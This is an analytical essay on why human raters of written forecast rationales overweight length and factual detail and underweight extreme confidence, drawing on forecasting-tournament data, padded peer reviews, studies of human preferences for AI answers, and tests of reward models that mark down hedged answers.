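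Disagreement among the raters explains only a small part of why their average rating predicted accuracy so poorly. They did disagree a lot. For pairs of raters who had at least 100 rationales in common, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.33. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.24. But averaging over 11 raters removes most of this noise. If the typical correlation between two raters is 0.33, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.85 for 11 of them. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise the correlation with accuracy only from 0.07 to about 0.08. Disagreement matters more for anyone who relies on a single reader, whose ratings would correlate with accuracy at only about 0.04.

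The ratings were easy to predict. Predictions from a lasso regression on the EQM patterns and length correlated with the average rating at 0.74. Fact Based alone correlated with ratings at 0.64, and the square root of word count at 0.62, but length correlated with accuracy at −0.03 in this sample.

### Comparing the two sets of weights

The raters look fairly sensible when we consider each feature separately. They tended to give higher ratings to texts with features that went with better forecasts, such as facts and concrete reasoning, and lower ratings to texts that relied on gut feeling or oversimplified. Across all features, the correlations with ratings and the correlations with accuracy are themselves correlated at 0.45.

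Most of that agreement disappears when all the features are included in one regression. Karvetski and colleagues regressed ratings and accuracy separately on the same fifty patterns and length, then scaled each set of weights so that their absolute values added up to 1. The two sets of weights correlated at only 0.06.

Length had the largest weight in the ratings and a small negative weight for accuracy. Raters were right to see facts as a good sign, since factual rationales tended to come with better forecasts, but they counted facts far too heavily. Fact Based had a large weight in the ratings and very little for accuracy. Presumably factual rationales also tend to be concrete and specific, so facts add little once the regression accounts for the other patterns.

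Extreme Confidence, by contrast, had the largest weight for accuracy, a negative one, but almost no weight in the ratings. Raters underweighted this feature more than any other, failing to mark down writers who said flatly that something would or would not happen.

The researchers also published the weights from two related regressions, which show the mismatch in more detail. The first column gives the change in average rating, in points on the five-point scale, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. The second gives the change in Brier score relative to the crowd, from the full sample of 55,463 forecasts. Because the units differ, weights can be compared only within a column.

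| Feature | Weight in ratings | Weight for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.179 | −0.005 |
| Fact Based | 0.133 | 0.003 |
| Uses easily found news or data | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| Concrete Reasoning | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | 0 | 0.017 |
| Confirmation Bias | 0 | −0.011 |
| Extreme Confidence | 0 | −0.024 |

(The first column comes from a lasso, hence the exact zeros, and the second from an ordinary regression. Length is the square root of word count in the first and plain word count in the second.)

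The features that most influence ratings add almost nothing to predictions of accuracy once the other features are included, and three of the most informative features have no influence on ratings. The exception is Forecast and Rationale Align, which is surprising because the raters never saw the forecast. They must have responded to something correlated with that alignment, perhaps a text that commits clearly to one outcome.

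The correlation of 0.06 between the two sets of weights is only a rough estimate, though, because many of the accuracy weights are mostly noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The features together explain only about 5% of the variation in forecast-level accuracy. If that were spread evenly over 51 uncorrelated features, each would have a standardised weight of about 0.03. With 5,190 rationales, the 95% margin of error on each weight is about ±0.027, and wider for features that are correlated with each other. The findings on length and Extreme Confidence are much firmer, since they concern the largest weights and the full sample of 55,463 forecasts shows the same pattern.

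### How much the wrong weights cost

The 0.06 also differs from the matching index $G$ in the lens model equation because, like a cosine similarity, it ignores the correlations between features. Karvetski and colleagues don't report $G$, but the correlations they report allow a rough estimate.

For predictability, $R_e$, we can use the composite's correlation with accuracy, 0.23. For consistency, $R_s$, we can use the 0.74 with which the features predicted the ratings. The composite also correlated with the ratings themselves, at 0.17. Whatever part of the ratings the features fail to predict should be uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the features, including the composite. The 0.17 is therefore roughly $G$ times $R_s$:

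$$G \approx \frac{0.17}{0.74} \approx 0.23$$

(That $G$ and $R_e$ both come out at 0.23 is a coincidence.) The features then account for this much of the raters' achievement:

$$G\,R_e\,R_s \approx 0.23 \times 0.23 \times 0.74 \approx 0.04$$

The actual figure was 0.07. The remaining 0.03 must come from the $C$ term, which makes $C$ about 0.05, the same as the average across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks. So the raters seem to have picked up a little information about the forecasts that neither the patterns nor length captured.

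A $G$ of 0.23 is very low compared with the averages between 0.63 and 0.77 that the two reviews of lens model studies found for judgment tasks without learning. In this task, the wrong weights reduced the features' contribution far more than inconsistency did. If the raters had been equally consistent but had weighted the features in proportion to their value, the features would have contributed 0.23 × 0.74 = 0.17 instead of 0.04. Perfect consistency with the same weights would have raised the contribution to only 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.05.

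That last figure also means that a model of these raters would do slightly worse than the raters themselves. The models in Dawes's five comparisons all beat their judges, but these raters' weights are so poor that applying them consistently would help little, and the model would lose the raters' extra insight.

The estimate is approximate. The equation assumes that both predictions are least-squares fits to the same 5,190 rationales, but the composite was built from earlier seasons. A fit to the fourth season would have had a higher $R_e$, partly by fitting noise. GPT-4o also saw the probability when it scored the patterns, so some of the composite's 0.23 came from information the raters did not have. Both problems could change $G$ noticeably, but they are unlikely to raise it to a typical value.

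### A second set of forecasts

The ratings looked much better in the second dataset, which came from a forecasting experiment called the Team Dynamics study. Participants first forecast alone and later rated other people's rationales by how helpful they were for updating their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues used 42,809 rationales, each with at least ten words and three ratings, on 24 questions. They applied the composite from the ACE tournament without refitting it.

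Participants forecast quantities rather than the probabilities of events. For each quantity, they gave a lower value that they thought had a 25% chance of being too high, a median, and an upper value that they thought had a 75% chance of being too high. The score for each value is the pinball loss, which grows in proportion to the miss and, for the lower and upper values, also depends on its direction. For example, an outcome 20 units above the upper value gives a loss of 0.75 × 20 = 15, while an outcome 20 units below it gives a loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5. The questions used different units, so the researchers then ranked all forecasts on each question from best to worst.

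| Correlation with accuracy | Average helpfulness rating | EQM composite |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (42,809) | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Forecasters (2,221) | 0.33 | 0.46 |

For single forecasts, the ratings predicted accuracy slightly better than the composite, and the difference was statistically clear. The ratings also continued to separate better from worse forecasts in the middle and upper thirds, where the composite added almost nothing. For forecasters, the composite predicted accuracy much better than the ratings, and that difference was also clear.

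Yet the raters seem to have rewarded much the same features as in the ACE tournament. Length (0.53) and Fact Based (0.43) were again the two features most correlated with ratings, though their order was reversed. A model fitted to the ACE ratings predicted the new ratings at 0.54, despite different raters, questions and instructions.

It isn't clear why similar preferences worked so much better. The composite and the ratings correlated at 0.26 in this dataset, and multiplying that by the composite's 0.16 gives 0.04, about the same overlap as in the ACE tournament. The other 0.15 must come from something else the raters responded to. They may have had insight into, for instance, whether a predicted quantity was plausible. Or length and facts may have been more informative on these questions, in which case the raters' weights were closer to right than the weights from the ACE tournament. Karvetski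 and colleagues report how length related to ratings in this dataset but not how it related to accuracy, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

At the least, we can't generalize the 0.07 from the ACE tournament to human raters as a whole. Raters preferred length and facts in both datasets, but only one dataset supports the claim that this preference makes ratings nearly useless for judging single forecasts.

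The second dataset does settle a different worry, that GPT-4o could have seen the answers in training and given higher scores to rationales that turned out to be right. This was possible for the ACE questions, whose answers were known by 2015. The Team Dynamics questions resolved in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended in October 2023, and the composite did nearly as well there as in the ACE tournament.

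### Were the raters at fault?

The ACE raters had less information than GPT-4o. Without the probability, they could not tell whether a forecast matched its rationale, which was the single most informative pattern in the full sample, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing it. But they could recognize Extreme Confidence, because it is defined by what the writer says, and a rater can see the word "will" as well as a language model can.

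But GPT-4o may have used the forecast as well as the words. It might give the same rationale a higher score for Extreme Confidence with a forecast of 2% than with a forecast of 20%. The researchers tested six variations of the prompt, such as shuffling the patterns, but all six included the probability. Scoring the rationales again without it would show how much of the weight on Extreme Confidence came from text the raters could see. Adding the distance between each forecast and 50% to the regression would also help show this.

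The raters were also answering the researchers' question, which was about usefulness and the checklist. A longer text has more room for the checklist items, so raters may have given some of the weight to length because they were following instructions. No item directly covers whether the writer sounds too sure, although the one about considering unlikely events comes close. The instructions could explain the ACE ratings, but not why length was just as prominent in the Team Dynamics study, where raters judged only whether a rationale had helped them.

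Schwartz and colleagues tested usefulness directly, using an overlapping set of 8,498 rationales from the same tournament. They measured a rationale's influence by how often readers changed their own forecasts after seeing it, and its benefit by whether those changes made the forecasts more accurate. Ratings correlated with influence at 0.45 but with benefit at only 0.01, so raters were good at judging which rationales would change readers' forecasts but apparently could not tell which would improve them.

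Some of that second result is noise, since many of the benefit scores rest on a single reader who changed a single forecast. Schwartz and colleagues therefore tested their predictions of benefit on 500 rationales that had each led to more than three forecast changes. Length correlated with benefit at 0.02 in this set. Predictions from a model based on words, parts of speech and topics correlated at 0.21, so the texts contained signs of whether they would help a reader. The same length measure correlated with ratings at 0.59.

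The wording of the rationales supports the same conclusion. With length held fixed, mentions of news and articles, numbers, and quotation marks were associated with high ratings. Improvements in readers' forecasts were instead associated with words such as "no" and "unlikely", and with conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas", which relate one consideration to another. The raters' preference for factual presentation therefore looks questionable even by the standard of usefulness, at least when that means better forecasts for the reader.

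The Brier score can penalize a confident miss much more than it rewards a confident hit. If the crowd is at 90% and a forecaster says 99%, the forecaster gains about 0.01 on the crowd if the event happens and loses 0.17 if it doesn't. The forecaster beats the crowd on average only if the true chance is above 94.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. This is fair because it rewards extreme forecasts from people who have good reason for them. A negative weight on Extreme Confidence therefore suggests that, on average, the people who wrote this way did not have good enough reason. But the size of the weight could depend heavily on a small number of bad misses, and a rater who cares mainly about how often a forecaster lands on the right side would have less reason to mark such texts down.

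The pinball loss doesn't square misses, and ranking limits the influence of any single large miss. The composite, in which Extreme Confidence has the largest negative weight, still predicted accuracy in the Team Dynamics data. This is mild evidence that the result doesn't depend on squared errors, but Karvetski and colleagues don't report how well Extreme Confidence alone predicted accuracy there.

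The positive weight on Inevitable or Impossible is a harder problem, because that feature's definition is close to that of Extreme Confidence. A text one standard deviation above average on both would lose 0.024 for Extreme Confidence and gain 0.017 for Inevitable or Impossible, a net loss of only 0.007. A regression can exaggerate both weights when overlapping features get opposite signs. Extreme Confidence also went with lower accuracy when the researchers looked at it alone, so the negative sign of its weight is probably right, but the size is less certain.

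The two weights may also reflect a real difference. A writer who says that the constitution rules out an election before June has given a reason why the event is impossible, while one who says that the president will resign has only made a strong prediction. If so, raters should ask what the certainty is based on. They should not simply reward hedging, because speculative words such as "could" and "might" also had a negative weight for accuracy (−0.009).

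Length is the only feature in these regressions that a computer can measure without error. GPT-4o's scores for the patterns are noisy. If raters responded to depth of knowledge, for example, and GPT-4o measured it poorly, length's weight could include some of depth's influence, and the raters would be less naive than they look. But if that depth had also predicted better forecasts, length should have had a positive weight in the accuracy regression too. Its weight there was slightly negative, so whatever quality raters associated with length did not improve single forecasts in the ACE tournament.

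All of these weights are correlations. Forecasters who avoid flat predictions may be more accurate because they are more careful in general, so teaching someone else to avoid the word "will" might not make their forecasts more accurate. This matters to anyone who wants to improve forecasts by rewarding certain features, but not to an evaluator who only has to decide which forecast to trust.

The tournament assigned some forecasters at random to a training module on probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who did not. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0. With length held fixed, they also scored higher on five patterns, including Fact Based, statistical reasoning and the use of accessible news or data. Their accuracy was practically the same as that of the untrained group (−0.12 against −0.13, p = 0.89).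 Other work on the tournament did find that training helped, and results from the first of the three seasons in this comparison tended in the same direction, so the sample may be too small to show a benefit. Length, facts and accessible news had the three largest weights in the ratings, so the ACE raters would presumably have given the trained forecasters higher marks even though their forecasts were no better.

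## Why length, facts and polish get too much weight

Raters in both forecasting datasets preferred long, factual rationales. Readers show a similar preference when they judge peer reviews, school essays and chatbot answers, and reward models trained on people's choices learn it too. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

### Visible features stand in for hidden ones

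A reader can't see whether a forecast will come true or how carefully its writer thought about it. Length and sources are easy to see, so a reader may judge the forecast by those instead.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested how length affects ratings of reviews at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers padded ten reviews of submitted papers, for instance by repeating a review's summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. The average review grew from 268 to 755 words without gaining any useful content. They randomly gave each of 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewers) either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. When one rating of each version of the same review is compared, the padded version's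 is higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

Citations can work the same way. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,927 Americans read answers from Google's AI search to questions such as how gun control affects crime. Reference links raised participants' trust in the answers, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check.

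Outside the laboratory, *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who compared answers from two AI systems, most of which had web search. The researchers estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning, and found a weight of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims. Users rewarded irrelevant citations (0.27) about as much as supporting ones (0.29).

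Not all readers do this. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations, and length had a weight of only 0.141. Perhaps these users were better able to tell whether a citation fitted, or more willing to check.

### Added detail makes a story seem more likely

A detailed story can seem more likely than a bare one, although adding an event to a prediction can never make it more probable. For any two events A and B,

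$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B) \le P(B)$$

because the chance of A given B is at most 1. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported a series of such errors in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). In October 1980, they asked 93 people to rank possible results by likelihood if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% ranked losing the first set but winning the match as more likely than losing the first set.

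Details seem to make a claim most convincing when they supply a cause. In another problem, 58% of respondents thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman also described a man under police investigation and asked students to rank possible findings by likelihood. One group's list included the finding that he had killed an employee, and the other group's added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. The version with the motive ranked higher on average, although he could have killed the employee for some other reason.

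A common objection is that people who see both options might misread the shorter one, taking "lose the first set" to mean "lose the first set and the match". Tversky and Kahneman checked this by asking 56 other students which results fitted each statement, and nearly all of them read the shorter one literally. The students in the murder problem never saw both versions, and neither did the professional forecasters in a study described in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave higher probabilities.

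Critics have also argued that "probable" can mean something closer to "plausible" in everyday speech. But 65% of students made the same kind of error when betting real money on die rolls, choosing a sequence that was just one of the other options with an extra roll added. Wording does matter, since the fallacy becomes much less common when people think in frequencies, such as how many out of 100 people fit each description.

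Someone rating a rationale should treat a detail that is evidence differently from one that is part of the prediction. In the budget example, the committee's vote of 19 to 12 has already happened, and it should make the budget more likely to pass. But suppose the forecaster had written that the opposition will withdraw its amendments, the smaller party will then back the government, and parliament will vote on 29 March. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 51% chance, however well the steps fit together. The conjunction studies therefore help explain why readers might overrate detailed scenarios, but they explain less well why the forecasting raters liked verifiable facts so much.

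### Easy reading feels like truth

People also tend to trust what they can read easily, an effect that psychologists attribute to processing fluency. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. They were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true.

Fluency could explain why evaluators favor polish, such as smooth sentences and clear headings, but it poorly explains why they favor length. The padded reviews at NeurIPS scored higher even though they were repetitive and nearly three times as long, which can't have made them easier to read.

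### One good impression colours the rest

The halo effect is the tendency for one impression to influence judgments of everything else. Goldberg and colleagues also asked raters to score the reviews on four specific criteria, each on a five-point scale, and the padded reviews scored higher on all of them. The gain was largest for coverage (0.83), which is partly understandable because a copied abstract can look like coverage. But raters also scored the padded reviews higher on understanding of the paper (0.25) and support for their judgments (0.31), neither of which padding can improve. The trial can't distinguish whether this pattern came from a halo effect or from raters using length as a substitute for each quality separately, since either would produce it.

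The same researchers found a clearer case when authors rated reviews of their own papers. They compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other raters had scored them within a point of each other. The authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher overall and higher on every criterion, including how well the reviewer understood the paper (1.12 points). Some negative reviewers may have misunderstood the paper in ways the other raters missed, but the favourable verdict probably made the rest of the review look better too. If people judge forecasts the same way, a rater impressed by dates and vote counts may be less inclined to object to the flat "will" at the end.

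### Raters rarely find out when they were wrong

People who rate the rationales behind forecasts usually never find out which forecasts came true, so they don't get the feedback they would need to correct the weight they give each feature. Weather forecasters get that feedback the next day. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, people's weights were further from the best ones in tasks without learning, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

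Experience without this kind of feedback doesn't seem to remove the preference for length. Meta-reviewers scored the padded reviews 0.39 points higher and ordinary reviewers scored them 0.58 points higher, but with only 124 meta-reviewers, the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, found that highly trained raters gave longer English essays higher marks than the writers' language proficiency could explain. Missing feedback can only explain why wrong weights persist, so one of the other mechanisms has to explain why they favour length.

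### Longer explanations of the same answer

A preference for longer explanations would be harmless if the extra text helped readers see whether the answer was right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They had language models answer multiple-choice and trivia questions, then explain the same answers at different lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. In total, 179 participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

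Longer explanations made participants more confident that the answers were right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants rated the correct one more likely to be right 57% of the time with the shortest explanations and 54% with the long ones. Chance would be 50%, and the difference between 57% and 54% is probably noise. Most participants knew little about the topics, which may be why the extra text didn't help them. The long explanations also gave more reasons, so we can't tell whether the added reasons or the added length raised participants' confidence.

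Two experiments from 2026 changed the kind of support that people received, rather than only its length, with similar results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 70% of the AI's answers were correct in every group. Participants whose supporting information came from a language model trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers, but no group was clearly better at recognising the wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations led people to follow an AI's predictions more often. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. (That breakdown was exploratory.)

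In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), participants chose between more and less sustainable options, and the difference in length between the two options' explanations did not clearly predict their choices (odds ratio 1.24, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.84). That interval is wide enough to include a fairly large effect. The explanations were also short, averaging 29 words in one condition, and participants were choosing what they wanted rather than judging whether something was true.

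### What people reward in AI answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated the weights that people give to features of chatbot answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same prompt, so the researchers could compare the ratings that one person gave to different answers. Their regression included twelve features, plus the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen.

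| Feature | Change in rating for one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Refusals or AI disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, 5.56, but it explains only a small part of the ratings, which typically differed by 52 points between the best and worst answers to a prompt. In later turns, where people compared two answers from the same model, the weight on length was 1.84, so some of the 5.56 may reflect other differences between the models' answers.

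Chen and colleagues also examined how factual and informative participants thought their chosen answers were. Longer answers seemed more factual, with a standardised weight of 0.09. Informational density, measured as numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, had a weight of only 0.01.

People seem to have responded to the amount of text more than to the amount of information in it. If they had valued longer answers for the extra facts, they should have valued denser answers too, because doubling an answer's density adds as many facts as doubling its length. But density made almost no difference. I would not rely too heavily on a count of capital letters alone, since it includes names whether or not they are relevant, but the result fits with the padded reviews.

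PRISM shows what weights people used, but it can't show whether those weights were wrong because it doesn't record whether the answers were correct. The median answer was only 57 words long, and at that length a longer answer may well be better. People may weight length differently when they read the much longer answers that newer models can write.

Li and colleagues did include correctness among the twelve attributes they used to study preferences between model-written rationales. Their data were people's choices on 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and on 80 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. They ranked the attributes with SHAP, a method that divides each predicted choice among the attributes that contributed to it. Three language models and the researchers scored the attributes, producing eight lists of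 the five most influential.

Correctness appears in all eight lists, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. The high rank of completeness suggests one reason people like long rationales, since an explanation that includes every step tends to be longer. Conciseness appears in five lists, but it counted in a rationale's favour in three and against it in two. Readers may want all the steps without padding, or the scorers may have disagreed about what is concise. Grammar appears in none, perhaps because language models make so few grammatical mistakes that it rarely separates two answers.

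### What raters know about their own weights

Raters who knew they overweighted length could try to correct for it. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important seven attributes were to them, and factuality averaged 89 out of 100. But participants who rated an attribute as more important did not clearly give more weight to the text measure that Chen and colleagues designed for it. On average, the weight rose by 0.09 rating points for each standard deviation of rated importance (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25).

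People may still be reporting accurately what they value. When Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer, the figure rose to 0.93. So people who care about factuality favour models that others find factual. But we can't tell from their stated priorities that people tend to see long answers as factual.

Direct comments about length were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more.

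Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies, and at 0.57 in a third about movies. Observers who saw the same choices estimated the weights less accurately, which suggests that participants weren't just inferring their weights from their choices.

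The difference is probably that Morris and colleagues listed the attributes for their participants, while someone reading a rationale has to pick out the features unaided and may never think of length. If so, asking raters how much length mattered should work better than asking why they liked a text.

A rater's list of reasons is likely to be incomplete, even if the questions are careful and the answers honest. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting which texts people favour, across 42 tasks from mathematics to fiction. Models trained directly on the texts did better than models limited to criteria the researchers could put into words, even after a long automated search for them. The stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to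 85% in a group of fields that includes peer review. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that people know the rest but can't express it.

### When length and facts deserve their weight

Longer texts are often better. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found that papers with longer referee reports tended to receive more citations, perhaps because the referees had asked for more improvements, although important papers may also attract longer reports. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters who wrote more also tended to be somewhat more accurate, as did forecasts with more factual rationales.

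All of this is consistent with the padding trial. Length is informative when people write more because they have more to say, so a busy reader who relies on it might do reasonably well until writers start to pad.

How much people reward length also depends on the question. In *Search Arena*, the weight on length was 0.156 for factual lookups, less than half the overall figure, probably because someone who wants a date has little use for three paragraphs.

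The other defence is that facts such as the committee vote are useful to know whatever happens to the budget. That holds for raters who were asked what they found useful, but not for the participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. They were asked how likely an answer was to be correct, and they still gave higher probabilities when the explanation was longer.

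## Why stated confidence is weighted wrongly

Extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign in the ACE rationales, but the raters gave it almost no weight. One reason may be that confidence is harder to interpret than length or facts. Its value as evidence depends on how often the writer is right when they sound that sure, and raters can't learn this from a single text.

### The same words from different writers

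A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose two forecasters each write that an event "will" happen, meaning 97%. The first is calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.03 (lower is better). The second is right only 70% of the time when they write "will", and averages 0.28. A third forecaster who says 65%, and is right 65% of the time, averages 0.23. So a reader should prefer the first forecaster's "will" to the third's 65%, but the third's 65% to the second's "will".

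People who write "will" must be right more than about 76% of the time for flat wording to predict better scores than the third forecaster's, and below that rate it predicts worse ones. Whether flat wording should count for or against a forecast therefore depends on who is writing, and a reader can learn that only from track records.

An extreme claim is also correct when the evidence is extreme. If officials have counted 95% of the votes and one candidate leads by 20 points, "she will win" is a better forecast than "she will probably win". The negative weight in the ACE data is an average over writers with and without such evidence, and it might well differ for professionals who learn the next day whether they were right.

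### What people make of a confident source

Several older experiments suggest that people overvalue confidence. In *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* (2001), Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen found that lay people preferred predictions with probabilities closer to certainty. Paul Price and Eric Stone proposed a "confidence heuristic" in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004). Their participants compared financial advisers and tended to judge the one who gave more extreme probabilities as more knowledgeable, even when that adviser was overconfident.

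A reader with no other information might do well to follow the more confident source. People who know more about a subject usually have reason to be more confident about it, but this heuristic fails when the source is confident about everything.

People do seem to correct for this once they catch a confident source in an error. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors at first believed the more confident of two witnesses. After learning that both had made a mistake, the jurors found the one who had been less sure of the mistaken claim more credible. But people have to see the mistake to correct for it, and those who rate the rationales behind forecasts rarely do.

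In the eleven experiments of Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated it or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a probability or a range, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they more often picked the adviser who gave uncertain advice. Readers seem to object much more to an adviser's self-doubt than to a 70% forecast, which an adviser can state confidently.

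Recent work on AI answers mostly uses hedges that express self-doubt. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) discusses which users want to hear about uncertainty and cites a study of search answers by Kim and colleagues (2024). In that study, first-person hedges made users less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them, but made the users' own answers more accurate. These results are consistent because lower confidence in a model that is often wrong is an improvement.

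How much a hedge helps depends on whether it appears where the speaker is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI partner hedged on exactly the turns where it was wrong. Participants accepted 34% of those turns, versus 59% in a comparison condition. Their acceptance of correct turns, which had no hedge, fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%.

In a second design, the AI hedged when it estimated that its uncertainty was high, and 69% of its hedges were on real errors. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the errors it hedged, and from 87% to 49% on the correct turns it hedged by mistake. On the errors it failed to hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The experiment was small, and the overall differences in this design could be due to chance. But participants showed no sign of being able to tell deserved hedges from undeserved ones. They gave weight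 to every hedge, which works only as well as the AI is calibrated.

### Why forecasting raters ignored confidence

Karvetski and colleagues found that the ACE raters neither rewarded nor penalized flat predictions, although they should have rewarded them if people take confidence for competence. Gaertig and Simmons draw a distinction that could plausibly explain this result. Extreme Confidence describes how certain the writer makes the event sound ("the president will resign"), whereas advisers lose credibility when they say that they themselves are uncertain ("I'm not sure"). If readers are fairly indifferent to how certain the event sounds, the weight of Extreme Confidence in their ratings should be close to zero.

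The raters may also have disagreed. Some might have read "will" as a sign of knowledge, while others, who knew the tournament's advice to consider unlikely events, might have read it as carelessness. Averaging over about eleven raters would then hide two opposite effects. Fitting a separate regression for each rater who scored many rationales would show whether the raters disagreed or simply gave the word no weight.

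The settings also differed. Price and Stone's participants compared advisers whose probabilities they could see. The ACE raters read paragraphs without seeing any probabilities, and the length of the paragraphs and the facts in them gave the raters much more to judge by.

Whatever the explanation, giving stated confidence zero weight was still a mistake. An evaluator with no preference for confident writers can still lose accuracy by ignoring a feature that predicts errors. Experiments that look for a bias towards confidence would miss this mistake, because these evaluators don't have that bias.

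### Reward models mark down hedged answers

In early work, Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to otherwise identical answers when a higher numerical confidence followed them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which recounts this result, traces the preference to the human raters behind the training data, who tend to choose against expressions of uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues (2024) also found that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers, both when the researchers made the answers more assertive and when assertiveness varied on its own. This second effect is worse than a preference for confident answers because it makes raters' judgments of correctness depend on tone.

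Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard (Skywork-Llama-8B). They took questions from four benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer came in a plain version ("The answer is ...") and a hedged one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four combinations as follows, where $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, $U$ the hedge and $r$ the score:

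$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

So the hedge should cost a correct answer a little and earn an incorrect one a little, and correctness should always count for more. The table gives the share of pairs in which the first answer got the higher score, averaged over the four benchmarks. (The first column adds the reported loss from hedging back to the second.)

| Reward model | Plain correct over plain wrong | Hedged correct over plain wrong | Hedged wrong over plain wrong |
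|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 50% | 40% | 34% |

Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. For the three strongest models, accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from random guessing. When both versions were wrong, all five models usually gave the higher score to the one that expressed no doubt.

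Reward models usually score a plain correct answer above a hedged version of it, even on questions where their own scores give no reason for certainty. Fein and colleagues separated the questions each model ranked correctly, where a higher score for the plain version could be justified, from those it got wrong. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version higher in 93 to 100% of cases on the questions it ranked correctly, depending on the benchmark, and in 87 to 100% on those it got wrong. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options. It scored the plain version higher 85% of the time when it was right and only 24% when it was wrong, as a well-calibrated evaluator would.

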